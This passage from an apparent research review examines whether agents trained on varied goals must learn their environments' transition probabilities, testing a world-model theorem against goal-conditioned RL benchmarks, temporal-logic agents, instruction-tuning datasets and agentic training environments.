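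In the windy version, the extraction method started with the information that a move could only end in the same cell or one of its four neighbours. This left five unknown probabilities for each move instead of 68. With one goal, these probabilities remained undetermined, as the theory predicts, and with three, the plans were within a few percent of optimal. This is the experiments' clearest demonstration that adding goals makes a model recoverable when outcomes depend on chance.

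The teleporting result may not be as strong relative to the theory as it looks, because most of this environment is not random. Only 16 of the 272 combinations of a cell and a move have uncertain outcomes, and all 16 start in a special cell. One of the two new tasks also ended in failure if the agent entered a special cell, so a good plan for it avoided those cells and didn't depend on where they led. Near-optimal plans are therefore weak evidence that 20 goals were enough to recover the random transitions.

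These agents also used hindsight replay, so even here they may have practised a different number of goals from the number the observer used. The experiment tests how many goals' values an observer needs to extract a model. It does not test how many goals an agent must train on before its values contain a model, which remains largely open.

### Agents that nobody has tested this way

Values can also be informative when an agent has only one reward. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied a model-free agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earned points for up to 22 achievements, such as making tools and mining a diamond. Its critic, a network that estimates the future reward from each state, served only to guide its training. The researchers edited individual features of a state and observed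 how the critic's estimate changed.

A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the tested states, the critic gave a higher estimate when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present than when either or both were missing. It gave a higher estimate for a ripe plant, which the agent could eat, than for an unripe one in 99.3%. The critic had evidently learned more than that diamonds are valuable. But these comparisons test only the order of the values, and many different sets of transition probabilities could produce the same order. Naderi and colleagues didn't recover any probabilities, and the agent had no separate goals to vary.

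The most direct test of Theorem 1 would use an agent trained to follow goals written in linear temporal logic. Several such agents exist, and some can attempt new combinations of goals without further training. Richens and colleagues proposed running Algorithm 1 or a variant on them as future work, but no one appears to have published such an experiment. Researchers could train similar agents on narrower and wider families of goals, offer them all the same bets, and compare the recovered probabilities. The test would require only the agents' actions, so it would also work on agents that never learn Q-values.

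## The goals used in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

Most goal-conditioned agents learn only to reach a given state, preferably soon. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such agents, defines the aim as learning to reach any state from any other in the fewest steps. It starts from a controlled Markov process without rewards, as Theorem 1 does, but allows only discounted reach goals, one for each state. Such an agent accepts only a state as its goal, so it can't be given a probe goal. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) lists among the limitations of the approach that goals are hard to define when they don't reduce to a single state.

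### Where training goals come from

A robot arm has infinitely many conceivable states, and it can't reach some of them. Researchers therefore usually choose goals from states that the agent has already visited or that appear in its training data.

In OGBench, the agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. To train its value estimates, Park and colleagues pair each recorded state with a goal. The goal is the state itself in 20% of cases, a later state from the same recording in 50%, and a random state from the whole dataset in 30%. With their usual discount of 0.99, the later state is about 100 steps ahead on average, unless the recording ends first. For most datasets, the policy trains only on goals from later in the same recording.

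Agents that collect their own experience often use hindsight relabelling, as Letcher and colleagues' agents did. If the maintenance robot sets off for the office but ends up at the covered machine, its record of the attempt becomes an example of how to reach the covered machine. For some of their agents, Bortkiewicz and colleagues relabel about half of the goals with the final state of each attempt. Some of the resulting goals are trivial. In their Pusher environment, an arm has to push a puck to a target, but early in training it rarely touches the puck, so the relabelled goal is often for the puck to be where it already was.

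Relabelling can also distort an agent's estimates of probability. Suppose that a repair to the open machine works with probability 0.3 and that each attempt lasts one step. The robot makes 100 attempts to get the machine running and relabels half of them with the state they ended in. The 50 it leaves alone include 15 successes. Of the 50 it relabels, the 15 successes keep the goal "running", while the 35 failures become successes at the goal "open". The records for "running" now show 30 successes in 65 attempts, or 46%. In general, when half the attempts are relabelled, a true probability of p appears as 2p/(1 + p). This figure rises with p, so the robot still ranks its actions correctly, which is all that a one-step reach goal requires, but it would lose many bets on how often a repair works.

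A curriculum chooses goals by difficulty. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes its goals from recordings of an expert. Its method, Cago, counts how often the agent has come close to each step of a recording and finds the furthest step the agent has visited often enough, for example 100 times. It then picks a goal at random from the steps within some distance of that one, such as 10% of the recording's length on either side. If the recording has 200 steps and the agent often gets as far as step 120, the goal comes from steps 100 to 140. After reaching the goal, the agent explores further by imitating the expert, so both its goals and its exploration stay near routes the expert took.

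Cago also learns an explicit predictive model and trains its policy inside that model. So an agent with narrow goals can have a world model, but its competence at those goals doesn't prove that it has one.

Choosing goals in these ways makes sense because an agent learns little from goals it never achieves. But the resulting goals are strongly correlated. Neighbouring states in a recording tend to have similar values, so using them as goals gives nearly identical equations for the transition probabilities. Transitions that are rare in the data also lead to few goals.

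### What the benchmarks test

Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a second benchmark, JaxGCRL, for agents that collect their own experience.

| | OGBench | JaxGCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 8 types, with 85 datasets | 8 |
| Evaluation goals | 5 fixed pairs of start and goal per task, slightly randomised | Drawn from the training distribution, such as points on a circle around the start |
| Success | Agent or objects in the right place | Within a set distance of the goal at least once |
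| Time limit | 1,000 steps in the simplest mazes; the longest task takes about 3,000 | 1,000 steps |
| Random dynamics | Teleport mazes and Powderworld, a drawing task | None described |

Both benchmarks stop an attempt after a fixed number of steps, so the goals do have deadlines. But the policy's only inputs are the current state and the goal, so it can't choose riskier actions as time runs out.

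OGBench's goals are full states, but the tests check only a few features of them. In the mazes they check the agent's position but not its joint angles, and in the cube-arranging tasks they don't check the cubes' orientation. JaxGCRL's measure of success is also lenient. The agent only has to reach the goal once, so it can do well without being able to control what happens after it arrives. Bortkiewicz and colleagues observed that their simulated humanoid "flings" itself at the target and then falls over. Even with larger networks and more training, the best agent spent less than half of the episode near the goal on seven tasks.

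A benchmark can have many goals without requiring the agent to learn any probabilities, as in the hardest puzzle in OGBench. A robot arm presses buttons on a 4-by-6 grid, and each press switches the colour of that button and its neighbours. There are 16,777,216 colour patterns, and some goals take 24 presses. An agent that could produce any pattern would have to know what every button does, which is substantial knowledge of the environment. But pressing a given button always switches the same set of buttons, so the agent never has to estimate how likely an outcome is.

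The teleport mazes do involve chance. An agent that enters a black hole comes out of one of three white holes at random, and one of these leads to a dead end. To plan well, the agent must judge whether the shortcut is worth the risk. A method called QRL, which treats the number of steps between two states as a fixed distance, reached 86% of its goals in an ordinary point maze but only 4% in a teleport maze of the same size, so its skill at reach goals evidently didn't carry over to a maze with chance in it. Yet the scores are a poor measure of whether a method has learned the odds. GCIVL, which like QRL is biased towards lucky outcomes, scored highest of the six methods, at 45%, while GCIQL, a close relative without that bias, scored 24%. Even a perfect score would show only that the agent knows whether the odds are above or below a few thresholds.

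Low scores are partly intentional. Park and colleagues tried to include, for each type of task, at least one that the best method at the time completed 20% to 30% of the time, to leave room for improvement. In their original results, no method trained on the standard recordings could arrange four cubes, and the best method in the largest humanoid maze succeeded 12% of the time. Later methods may do better, but a benchmark designed this way can't be used to establish that agents are near-best on all of its goals.

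*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) still uses OGBench's five goals per environment, but makes each one a separate task with a reward for that goal alone. Its ten standard environments therefore give 50 tasks, and an agent trained on one task has only one goal.

### Agents that follow temporal logic

Agents that take instructions in linear temporal logic come much closer to the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues write that this work "maps precisely" onto their setting. An early example, LTL2Action (2021), processes the whole formula with a neural network and rewrites the formula as parts of it come true. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram whose states record how much of the instruction the agent has completed. The automaton serves as the agent's memory, which even shallow goals can require.

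DeepLTL trains on random reach-avoid sequences, in which each step has events to bring about and events to avoid in the meantime. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the sequence and −1 for triggering a forbidden event, which ends the episode. Training starts with a single event to reach and, once the agent is good enough, moves on to longer sequences that include events to avoid.

Some of the evaluation formulas are random and require the agent to visit three places in order, or to reach two places in turn while avoiding another each time. Others are more complicated. One roughly requires the agent to visit h and then i, and to visit e, f and g in order if it meets a, b, c or d before h. On 16 finite formulas of the more complicated kind, DeepLTL succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time, and LTL2Action between 7% and 100%. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, DeepLTL's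 average success rate on each of these formulas was at most 14 percentage points below the best possible.

This generalisation is impressive but uneven. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) tested DeepLTL on further formulas in one of the same environments, where a robot moves between coloured zones. On one group of four formulas, DeepLTL succeeded 9% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the paper's own method, GenZ-LTL. On two others, DeepLTL never succeeded, while GenZ-LTL succeeded more than 90% of the time. DeepLTL's worst-case failure rate over the formulas in both papers is therefore close to 1, which its results on the first 16 did not indicate.

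The language can express nearly everything the theorem requires. Its events are labels on states, such as being in a green zone, whereas probe goals also involve actions. A designer could fix this by including the last action in the state and giving every state its own label. With coarser labels, no formula can distinguish two transitions that lead to the same zone. The agent's sequences can express "next" by forbidding everything except the wanted event.

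The formulas that people set are a much narrower family. Jackermeier and Abate's evaluation patterns include no count or streak of attempts at one uncertain transition. Some patterns are recurring goals, such as visiting a blue zone and a green one again and again, but a failed attempt only delays the agent. Jackermeier and Abate describe randomness in the layout, with letters or zones appearing in new places each episode, but not in the effects of actions. The random sequences in their main tests have at most three places to visit, although a further test uses longer ones. By comparison, a bet on ten repairs has a depth of 21.

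DeepLTL also handles "or" in a way that would cause errors in Algorithm 1. Its network learns to follow one sequence at a time. When a formula allows alternatives, a search lists the sequences that would satisfy it, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value. This compares the right probabilities for a bet between two streaks, but in a bet on a count, each branch includes many orders of success and failure, and the agent considers only the order with the highest estimated value rather than their combined probability.

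Suppose a repair works with probability 0.3 and the robot must bet on "at most two successes in ten" or "more than two". The most likely sequence that wins the first bet is eight failures in a row, with probability 0.058, and the most likely sequence that wins the second is three successes in a row, with probability 0.027. A robot that chose like DeepLTL would therefore bet on "at most two", which wins only 38% of the time. It would switch at k = 2 instead of k = 3, and with many tries the observer's estimate would settle near 0.23, even if the robot knew the probability of every sequence exactly. This calculation ignores a setting that lets the agent overlook minor departures from its sequence.

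It also ignores the discount. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they want efficient agents, and they accept a slightly lower chance of success. Discounting, like the time limit discussed earlier, would make the maintenance robot bet against successes too often. They note that their method works equally well with a scheme that doesn't penalise delay, which would match the theorem better.

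*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that describes each step of a sequence with a compact logical formula and lets the agent look ahead to later steps. An agent may need to look ahead if, for example, the door of the first room locks behind it. But the policy still receives only one sequence at a time. The match that Richens and colleagues describe is therefore between their goals and the instructions such agents can be given, rather than what the agents practise.

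### Agents meant to serve any reward

Some agents train without any particular reward and accept one afterwards. Researchers call the larger ones behavioural foundation models. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced a well-known design, the forward–backward representation.

The forward-backward method uses two networks. The forward network takes a state, an action and a code z that stands for a way of behaving, and the backward network takes a possible future state. Each outputs a list of numbers. The dot product of the two lists estimates how much time the agent will spend in that future state, with later time discounted, if it takes the action and then behaves according to z. To set a task, a user averages the backward network's output over many recorded states, weighting each state by its reward, and gives the agent the result as its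 code. Training uses randomly drawn codes, so the agent practises random blends of features it has learned itself.

If the product were exact for every code, the agent would act optimally for any reward on states. In practice the lists are short, so the agent can exactly represent only the rewards in the linear span of its learned features. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared ten ways to train their agents, and a version of the forward–backward objective was among the four least effective. They tested only reach goals, so this is weak evidence about its performance on other rewards.

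Even if an agent acted perfectly for every reward on states, its actions could leave some transition probabilities undetermined. Suppose that in one step out of ten, whatever the robot does, a power cut interrupts it and leaves it either in the office or at the covered machine. For any given reward, the interruption adds the same amount to the value of every action. The robot's best choices are therefore the same whether it ends up in the office after 10% of power cuts or after 90%, and an observer who saw only its actions would learn nothing about this proportion. A probe goal would reveal it by making the robot bet on how many repair attempts end in the office.

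The robot's values do depend on the proportion, and a forward–backward agent computes values to act. Letcher and colleagues' theorem implies that exact values for rewards spanning all the states would determine every transition probability. For this family of goals, then, how much an observer can learn about the transition probabilities depends heavily on whether the observer can look inside the agent.

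### The families against the five conditions

The table compares these goals with the five features that make the probe goals work.

| Goals | Single out one transition | Two outcomes compete | Attempts repeat and count | Uncertain for the best agent | Agent near-best on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States from experience or demonstrations | No | Only as rival routes | No | Only if the environment is random | Unknown; training favours goals within reach |
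| OGBench's evaluation goals | No | Only as rival routes | No | In teleport mazes and Powderworld | No, by design |
| JaxGCRL's evaluation goals | No | Only as rival routes | No | Not intended | No; about 40% success on two hard tasks |
| LTL formulas set for DeepLTL | No | Yes, through "or" | No | Not intended | No; 86–100% on 16 formulas, 9% on four others |
| Any reward on states | No | Yes, through the reward's weights | No | Only if the environment is random | Only if the networks are exact |

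The column on repeated attempts varies the least. In all these families, an agent may try again after a failure, but the goal does not depend on how many attempts succeeded.

This comparison may be too strict, because the five features describe only one proof. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of goals would be sufficient. Bets between streaks work without bets on a count, and nobody has shown that every sufficient family must contain bets of either kind. The absence of probe goals from a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that its goals are too narrow. Proving that requires two different environments in which the same policy is perfect for those goals, like the two versions of the power cut. Such a pair exists for reach goals without a deadline, as shown earlier, so those goals are too narrow by this test as well.

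### Reach goals with deadlines

The most promising candidates among ordinary goals are reach goals with deadlines, such as "get the machine running within five steps". A failed attempt uses up time that the agent can't recover, so even the best agent may miss the deadline, and its choices can depend on the odds. If someone proved the theorem for these goals alone, it would apply to something close to standard practice.

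No such proof can cover every environment that Theorem 1 covers. Suppose the robot can repair the machine at either of two benches, and an attempt works with probability 0.30 at the first and 0.40 at the second. A failed attempt changes nothing, and moving the machine from one bench to the other takes one step and always works. Whenever the machine has run for a step, it breaks down and returns to the first bench. The observer knows all this except the two probabilities, and can ask the robot to reach any state within any number of steps.

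With H steps left at the first bench, the robot fails with probability 0.7^H if it stays and keeps trying, or 0.6^(H − 1) if it moves and then keeps trying. It should stay with three steps left, because 0.343 is less than 0.360, but move with four, because 0.216 is less than 0.240.

Now let the probabilities be 0.51 and 0.64. An attempt then fails with probability 0.49 at the first bench and 0.36 at the second, which are the squares of 0.7 and 0.6. Each plan's overall chance of failure is squared too, so the plan that was less likely to fail still is. The robot should still stay with three steps and move with four, and its best choice is also unchanged for every other deadline. The goals of getting the machine to one bench or the other don't help distinguish the environments, because the robot can achieve them by moves that always work. One policy is therefore perfect in both environments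 for every reach goal and every deadline.

A theorem would have to restrict the environments. In this example, knowing one of the two probabilities is enough. If the observer knows that the second is 0.40, the switch between three steps and four shows that the first is between about 0.29 and 0.32. Proving a theorem would require finding conditions under which all the comparisons an environment offers leave only one possible set of probabilities. Knowing only which transitions are possible isn't enough.

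The theorem would also have to allow for imperfect agents, which may be harder. A robot that never moved to the second bench would fall short of the best policy by at most about 4.4%, whatever the deadline, because the first bench is the better choice when time is short and the robot will almost certainly succeed at either bench when time is long. If the observer knew only that the robot's failure rate was at most 5%, never moving would be consistent with any probability from about 0.30 upwards at the first bench. In the bets on a count, a given mistake about the odds hurts performance more as the number of tries grows, but here it eventually has almost no effect as the deadline gets longer.

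The agent would also need to know its deadline. Researchers could add the number of remaining steps to the policy's inputs, a small change to existing benchmarks, and then check whether an agent's choices change with the deadline as the odds require.

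## The goals in instruction following and prompt-specified tasks

A probe goal fits in one English sentence, so anyone can type one into the prompt of a language model that controls a robot or a computer. Richens and colleagues write that their class of goals "includes instruction following". That is a fair description of what can be written in an instruction, but a model can understand the instruction perfectly and still bet on the less likely outcome.

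Scoring a probe goal is easy too. A few lines of code could count the successes in the log of the ten attempts and compare the count with the branch the agent chose. Developers face no technical obstacle to training models on such goals.

### What instruction sets contain

Developers teach a model that continues text to follow requests by training it on requests paired with good answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the sources of 2.27 million such examples. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the make-up of another set, which has 8.3 million examples from public data.

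| Type of request | *Olmo 3* | *Scaling Latent Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 38% | 42% |
| Code | 30% | 39% |
| Science | 4% | 10% |
| Chat and precise instructions | 20% | 9% |
| Safety | 4% | – |
| Languages other than English | 4% | – |

These totals overstate the variety. The largest source for Olmo 3 has 752,997 maths examples, but each problem appears about 16 times with different worked answers, so there are only about 47,000 different problems. Both sets also draw on the same public collection, OpenThoughts3.

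Requests from real users make up a small share of the examples. Most of those in the Olmo 3 set come from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that supplies 3.7% of the set. The developers removed or reduced examples on some common topics, such as greetings and requests for pictures. In the later reinforcement-learning stage, they train Olmo 3 on roughly 100,000 prompts in maths, coding, instruction following and chat.

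Nothing random happens when a model solves a maths problem. Some problems are about probability, but they usually give the chance and require a calculation. Maths training can therefore teach a model the arithmetic behind a bet on repairs, but not how often this machine's repairs succeed.

### Following new instructions

A model might still handle goals it has never practised. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) measured how many different instructions this takes in a very simple setting. They trained small language models to apply replacement rules to strings of letters, such as changing "iss" to "art" in "mississippi". The training set always had a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples of each rule they saw. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules applied new ones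 reliably.

The rules also had to be of different kinds. When Zhang and colleagues used only rules with a strict pattern, such as mirrored strings, the models failed on rules with a looser pattern. Mixing several kinds of pattern helped, as long as there were enough rules of each kind.

Large models show similar limits. IFEval, a popular test of whether models obey precise instructions, has only 25 templates, and by 2025 even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced 58 new constraints, and leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, met fewer than half of them. Reinforcement learning on 29 separate constraints helped raise one model's score on the 58 from 28.9% to 45.9%. *VerIF* (2025) found that training on five types of constraint improved performance on most of the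 types in IFEval, though several of these overlapped with the training types.

Another experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues bears more directly on probe goals. Many of their constraints contain a number, as in "at most N sentences". A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. The probe goals for one transition also differ only in a number, the threshold k. If the same pattern held for bets, training on a few thresholds would not be enough.

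Some of these constraints look very much like bets on a count, such as the instruction to mention the word "abrakadabra" at least three times. But writing a word always works, so a perfect writer would meet the constraint with certainty, and a failure shows only a lapse of control. These studies support the hope that competence can spread from practised instructions to new ones, but they don't test instructions whose outcome depends on chance.

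### One answer, scored at once

Most requests in the instruction sets call for a single answer. Reinforcement learning scores that answer immediately, using a reference solution, a program or another model. If we treat the whole answer as one action and its score as the next state, the request is a next-step goal, and even a perfect agent's choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. For example, a chatbot that learns to give the answer users like best only has to rank the answers. It makes the same choice whether users would like the best answer 60% of the time and the runner-up 50%, or the best 90% and the runner-up 10%.

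We could instead treat each word as an action. An answer is then a long sequence of actions, and the next-step result no longer applies. But the transitions are trivial, because choosing a word just adds it to the text. Either way, the model's environment doesn't contain a machine or a corridor.

The next-step result covers only the environment in which the agent acts, but an answer can be about a different environment. This gap matters more for language models than for robots. Someone could ask a model whether ten repairs of a particular machine are more likely to produce at most three successes or more than three, and mark the answer immediately. An observer who knew how the marking worked, and knew that the model answered correctly at every threshold, could recover p from these one-turn answers. A long interaction is therefore not essential, but the tasks have to include questions, at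 many different thresholds, about odds that the model must already know.

### Where the tasks for agents come from

Language-model agents act over many steps, running commands, searching the web, editing files and calling other software, known as tools. Since 2025, developers have trained these agents by reinforcement learning in large collections of artificial environments. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one common way to build these environments, which is to wrap existing tasks, program interfaces or code repositories in rules that let an agent act.

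The collections vary in how they work. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an automated agent built databases and tools, then wrote tasks for them, each with a solution and a Python function to check the result. In *SynthTools* (2025), a language model simulates every tool. *AgentMercury* (2026) creates imaginary companies and sets ten tasks in each, changing the starting data, the user's request and the marking scheme. *EnvFactory* (2026) uses far fewer environments, but verifies them and builds in dependencies between steps.

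| Collection | Environments | Tasks | Tasks per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, general agent | 1,827 | 4,417 | 2.4 |
| *SynthTools* | 6,800 | 79,925 | 12 |
| *AgentMercury* | 4,326 | 43,300 | 10 |
| *EnvFactory* | 85 | 2,575 | 30 |

Other laboratories report similar or larger numbers. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes tens of thousands of environments in more than 20 domains. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes thousands, built from real files and local imitations of professional software. Its tasks start from a survey of common professional work, and written criteria called rubrics determine whether the agent has succeeded. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developers drew on popular GitHub repositories, failures reported by employees, and recorded coding sessions. They kept the sessions that were especially complex or on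 which models had done badly.

The word "environment" has no fixed meaning in these reports. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) counts 21 environments, but each covers a whole type of task, such as maths or terminal use, and together they draw on 37 datasets. The larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) trains on a similar range that includes office work, search, coding and safety. A report that counts 21 environments may therefore cover a wider variety of tasks than one that counts several thousand.

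Many tasks also share a template. *Nemotron 3 Super* gives unusually detailed figures for the examples that its developers used before reinforcement learning:

| Type of task | Starting points | Resulting examples | Examples per starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 565 expert-written questions | 366,243 | about 650 |
| Command-line requests | 24 kinds of action | about 15,000 after filtering | about 625 |
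| Web development | 100 common tasks | 10,000 | 100 |
| Customer service | 838 domains | 279,116 | about 330 |

The developers created more financial questions by substituting different companies and years and having a model paraphrase the results. Changing the company changes the answer but hardly changes the steps needed to find it. The imaginary companies in *AgentMercury* also overlap, with 4,326 of them sharing 148 combinations of services.

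### Why a checkable task leaves little to chance

Developers want tasks that an agent can solve and checks they can trust. Both requirements tend to remove the uncertainty that probe goals depend on. If a task runs in predictable software and comes with a working solution, the best possible agent succeeds every time.

Suppose someone submitted a probe goal to a pipeline like the one for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, where several agents attempt each coding task and another agent looks for faults. With ten repairs, p = 0.3 and a threshold of three, the right bet loses and the wrong bet wins 35% of the time. The fault-finding agent would see the same choice pass on one run and fail on the next, and might well conclude that the check was broken.

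Some pipelines select tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For its customer-service data, *Nemotron 3 Super* describes simulating each scenario 16 times and dropping those in which the agent always succeeded or always failed. A probe goal could pass this filter, but so could a task without any randomness if the agent sometimes made mistakes. The filter therefore doesn't ensure that the outcome would be uncertain even for the best agent, as the theorem requires.

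These tasks still involve some chance. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601* reports deliberately adding noise to its environments because real tools are unreliable. But as with reach goals, an agent that can repeat a failed call has little need to know how often calls fail.

When a language model simulates the tools, the outcome probabilities are those of the simulation. An agent might learn that a simulated booking service rejects one request in twenty, which would be accurate for its training environment but perhaps quite wrong for any real service.

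### What more environments add

Adding training environments usually improves performance on new tasks, up to a point. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of environments from 0 to 1,978 raised an agent's average score in four test domains from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after about 500 environments. *EnvFactory* reports the same pattern for 50, 75 and 85 environments, but its second gain would be expected to be smaller because that step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

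Training on more environments doesn't always help agents generalize. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that use images as well as text. Their success in unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Every environment contributed 256 samples, so the larger sets involved more training overall, and the decline can't be explained by less practice in each environment. The result suggests that the choice of environments matters as much as their number.

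Training on more kinds of task seems to help more than training on more examples of the same kind. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones covering four kinds of task, such as predicting a program's output or finding inputs that break it. The smaller, more varied set led to better results on maths problems, which neither set contained. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on a single environment severely harmed performance on other benchmarks, while training on all 21 environments together gave stable gains.

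All these studies measure success on tasks. A higher score on unseen tasks shows that an agent is competent at more goals, but not how many transition probabilities can be worked out from those goals. An average of 38.5% is also far from near-best, since a perfect agent would presumably score close to 100% on those benchmarks.

### Correlated scores and correlated goals

Models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others. Scores can be correlated for reasons unrelated to what the goals reveal, so the correlation doesn't show that the benchmarks all test the same thing or that their goals are redundant.

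Suppose a laboratory gives twenty models two bets, one on repairs to the machine and one on attempts to get through the corridor. If larger models are better at both, the scores will be strongly correlated. But the repair bet doesn't measure anything about the corridor, so an observer who wants both probabilities needs both bets.

Scores on two goals can also be negatively correlated even though both goals test the same probability. Suppose there are two bets on ten repairs, with thresholds of two and three successes, and p is 0.3. A model that estimates p at 0.4 gets the first bet right and the second wrong, while a model that estimates it at 0.2 gets the first wrong and the second right. In a group of such models, the two scores would be negatively correlated, but the two bets together narrow down p more than either does alone.

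Whether two goals are redundant depends on which transitions each relies on and where the line between one choice and another falls for each. A table of scores doesn't contain this information. Hundreds of versions of one financial question are probably redundant in this sense because they call for the same steps, and they would be redundant even if models' scores on them differed.

Correlation also matters for a theorem in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), a version of Theorem 1 for agents that carry out intentions expressed in language. The theorem yields only a partial model, covering actions that do what the agent intends in a given state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. On a few tasks, the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible by more than a limit ζ, as long as the probability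 of this is below δ for each task. If ζ and δ are both 0.1 and the tasks have up to 100 steps, the error in a transition probability exceeds 0.155 with a probability of at most about 1.5%.

To reach this result, Khetarpal and colleagues assume that an agent's failure on one task is independent of its failures on others. But a mistaken belief about odds causes failures on many related tasks. A robot that takes p to be 0.5 instead of 0.3 bets wrongly at 20 neighbouring thresholds out of a hundred. If it failed independently at each threshold with probability 0.2, the chance of failing at those 20 together would be about one in 10^14. Under this assumption, the error that an observer would most want to detect is practically impossible. The theorem therefore suits an agent whose failures are scattered at random better than one with a mistaken belief.

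### Whether these tasks vary enough

The case that these tasks are varied enough to require a world model depends on whether a family of goals can be sufficient without bets on counts or streaks. Agents now practise on tens of thousands of tasks, some taken from real work. The environments also share rules. *AgentMercury* has 842 tools and 43,300 tasks, so if every task uses at least one tool, the average tool is used in more than fifty tasks. What an agent learns about a tool in one company carries over to the next, and different requests may test the same tool in different ways.

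Agents also face choices between uncertain options. A search agent with a limited number of steps has to decide whether to follow a weak lead or start again. A coding agent may have to choose between a quick patch that might fail and a slower rewrite. In each case the agent has to compare the chances of two routes, much as the maintenance robot compares the repair with the corridor. With enough such choices, the dividing lines could be closely spaced across the whole range of a probability. Open-ended requests from users add combinations that no designer would have thought of.

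However, the dividing lines accumulate only if the choices bear on the same transition, and most tasks weren't designed for that. Probe goals need about n tasks per transition, but the general-agent collection for *DeepSeek-V3.2* has 2.4 tasks per environment, and many tasks in other collections are variations on a template. The reports also don't describe tasks whose success depends on how many attempts at an uncertain step succeed.

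An agent can also usually look at what happened before it decides what to do next. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, cite the theorem of Richens and colleagues as a reason why long-running language-model agents need world models. But they argue that predicting a tool's response has limited value when the real tool will provide it. Search results, for instance, are hard to predict because they depend on changing web pages and hidden rankings, but an agent can easily get them by running the search. This is close to Brooks's argument against stored models. With probe goals, by contrast, the agent must commit itself before it can look.

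Sun and colleagues instead train their model to judge whether a proposed step will be critical to the task, useful exploration or unproductive. Replacing the steps judged unproductive raised average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative they tried. Like the critic's rankings in Crafter, these coarse judgements are consistent with many different sets of transition probabilities.

Competence also varies when the task stays the same. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports tests on a set of real software bugs under several harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. One version of the model fixed 71.3% of the bugs with one harness and 48.4% with another, though the bugs and the code were identical. So a model that can fix a bug may still fail when its tools look different. Larger models may be more consistent, but their average scores don't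 show how they do on their worst goals.

These tasks probably require an agent to know a good deal about what its tools do, but much less about how often an uncertain action succeeds. A coding agent that didn't know which command deletes a file would soon make serious mistakes. If it thought downloads failed 2% of the time when the true rate was 10%, it would retry the failed ones and carry on.

### What prediction teaches without goals

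If a language model has learned its environment's transition probabilities, the cause might be its training on text rather than varied goals. The model learns to predict text before it learns to follow instructions, and some of that text records what people did and what happened next. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out that the same training can teach a model to predict an action from a situation, or an outcome from an action, depending on what comes first in the text.

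Suppose that the training data includes thousands of maintenance logs, each with the entry "Cover off. Attempted repair. Result:" followed by "running" or "still broken". The usual loss for prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually appeared. If repairs succeed with probability p and the model gives "running" a probability of q, its average loss is

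−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. If p is 0.3, a model that predicts 0.5 has a higher average loss than one that predicts 0.3, and training pushes it towards the right value. It can therefore learn the transition probability from a single kind of record, with no goals at all. The logs do have to be representative. If technicians attempted only the easy repairs, the model would learn the success rate for those.

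A model can also work out some of an environment's rules from records in its prompt without knowing the goal. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes giving a language model sequences of actions and observations from small environments, with the names removed. The model recovered the basic structure of every environment, including that some of the state was hidden. But it never worked out the task in one environment, and in another it usually confused the agent's marker with the goal's.

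Developers mix prediction and goal-directed training in ways that are hard to separate afterwards. Before teaching Nemotron 3.5 Super to follow instructions, its developers trained it on 65 billion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from natural records of software development. About 41% of the mixture was reported problems paired with the changes that fixed them, 1% was raw logs of programs being built and tested, and another 10% was records of agents using tools. The developers left the tools' responses out of the loss, so the model learned to produce the agents' actions but wasn't directly trained to predict what the tools would return.

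To measure the effect of this extra stage, the developers then gave the same further training to models with and without it. With the usual harness, the two fixed almost the same share of bugs. With five other harnesses, the extra stage raised the share by 8.6 points on average. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* doesn't isolate the cause, and the agent records, which came from many harnesses, may account for much of the gain. But a researcher who examined the finished model couldn't tell whether its knowledge of software came from its goals, from those records or from the build logs.

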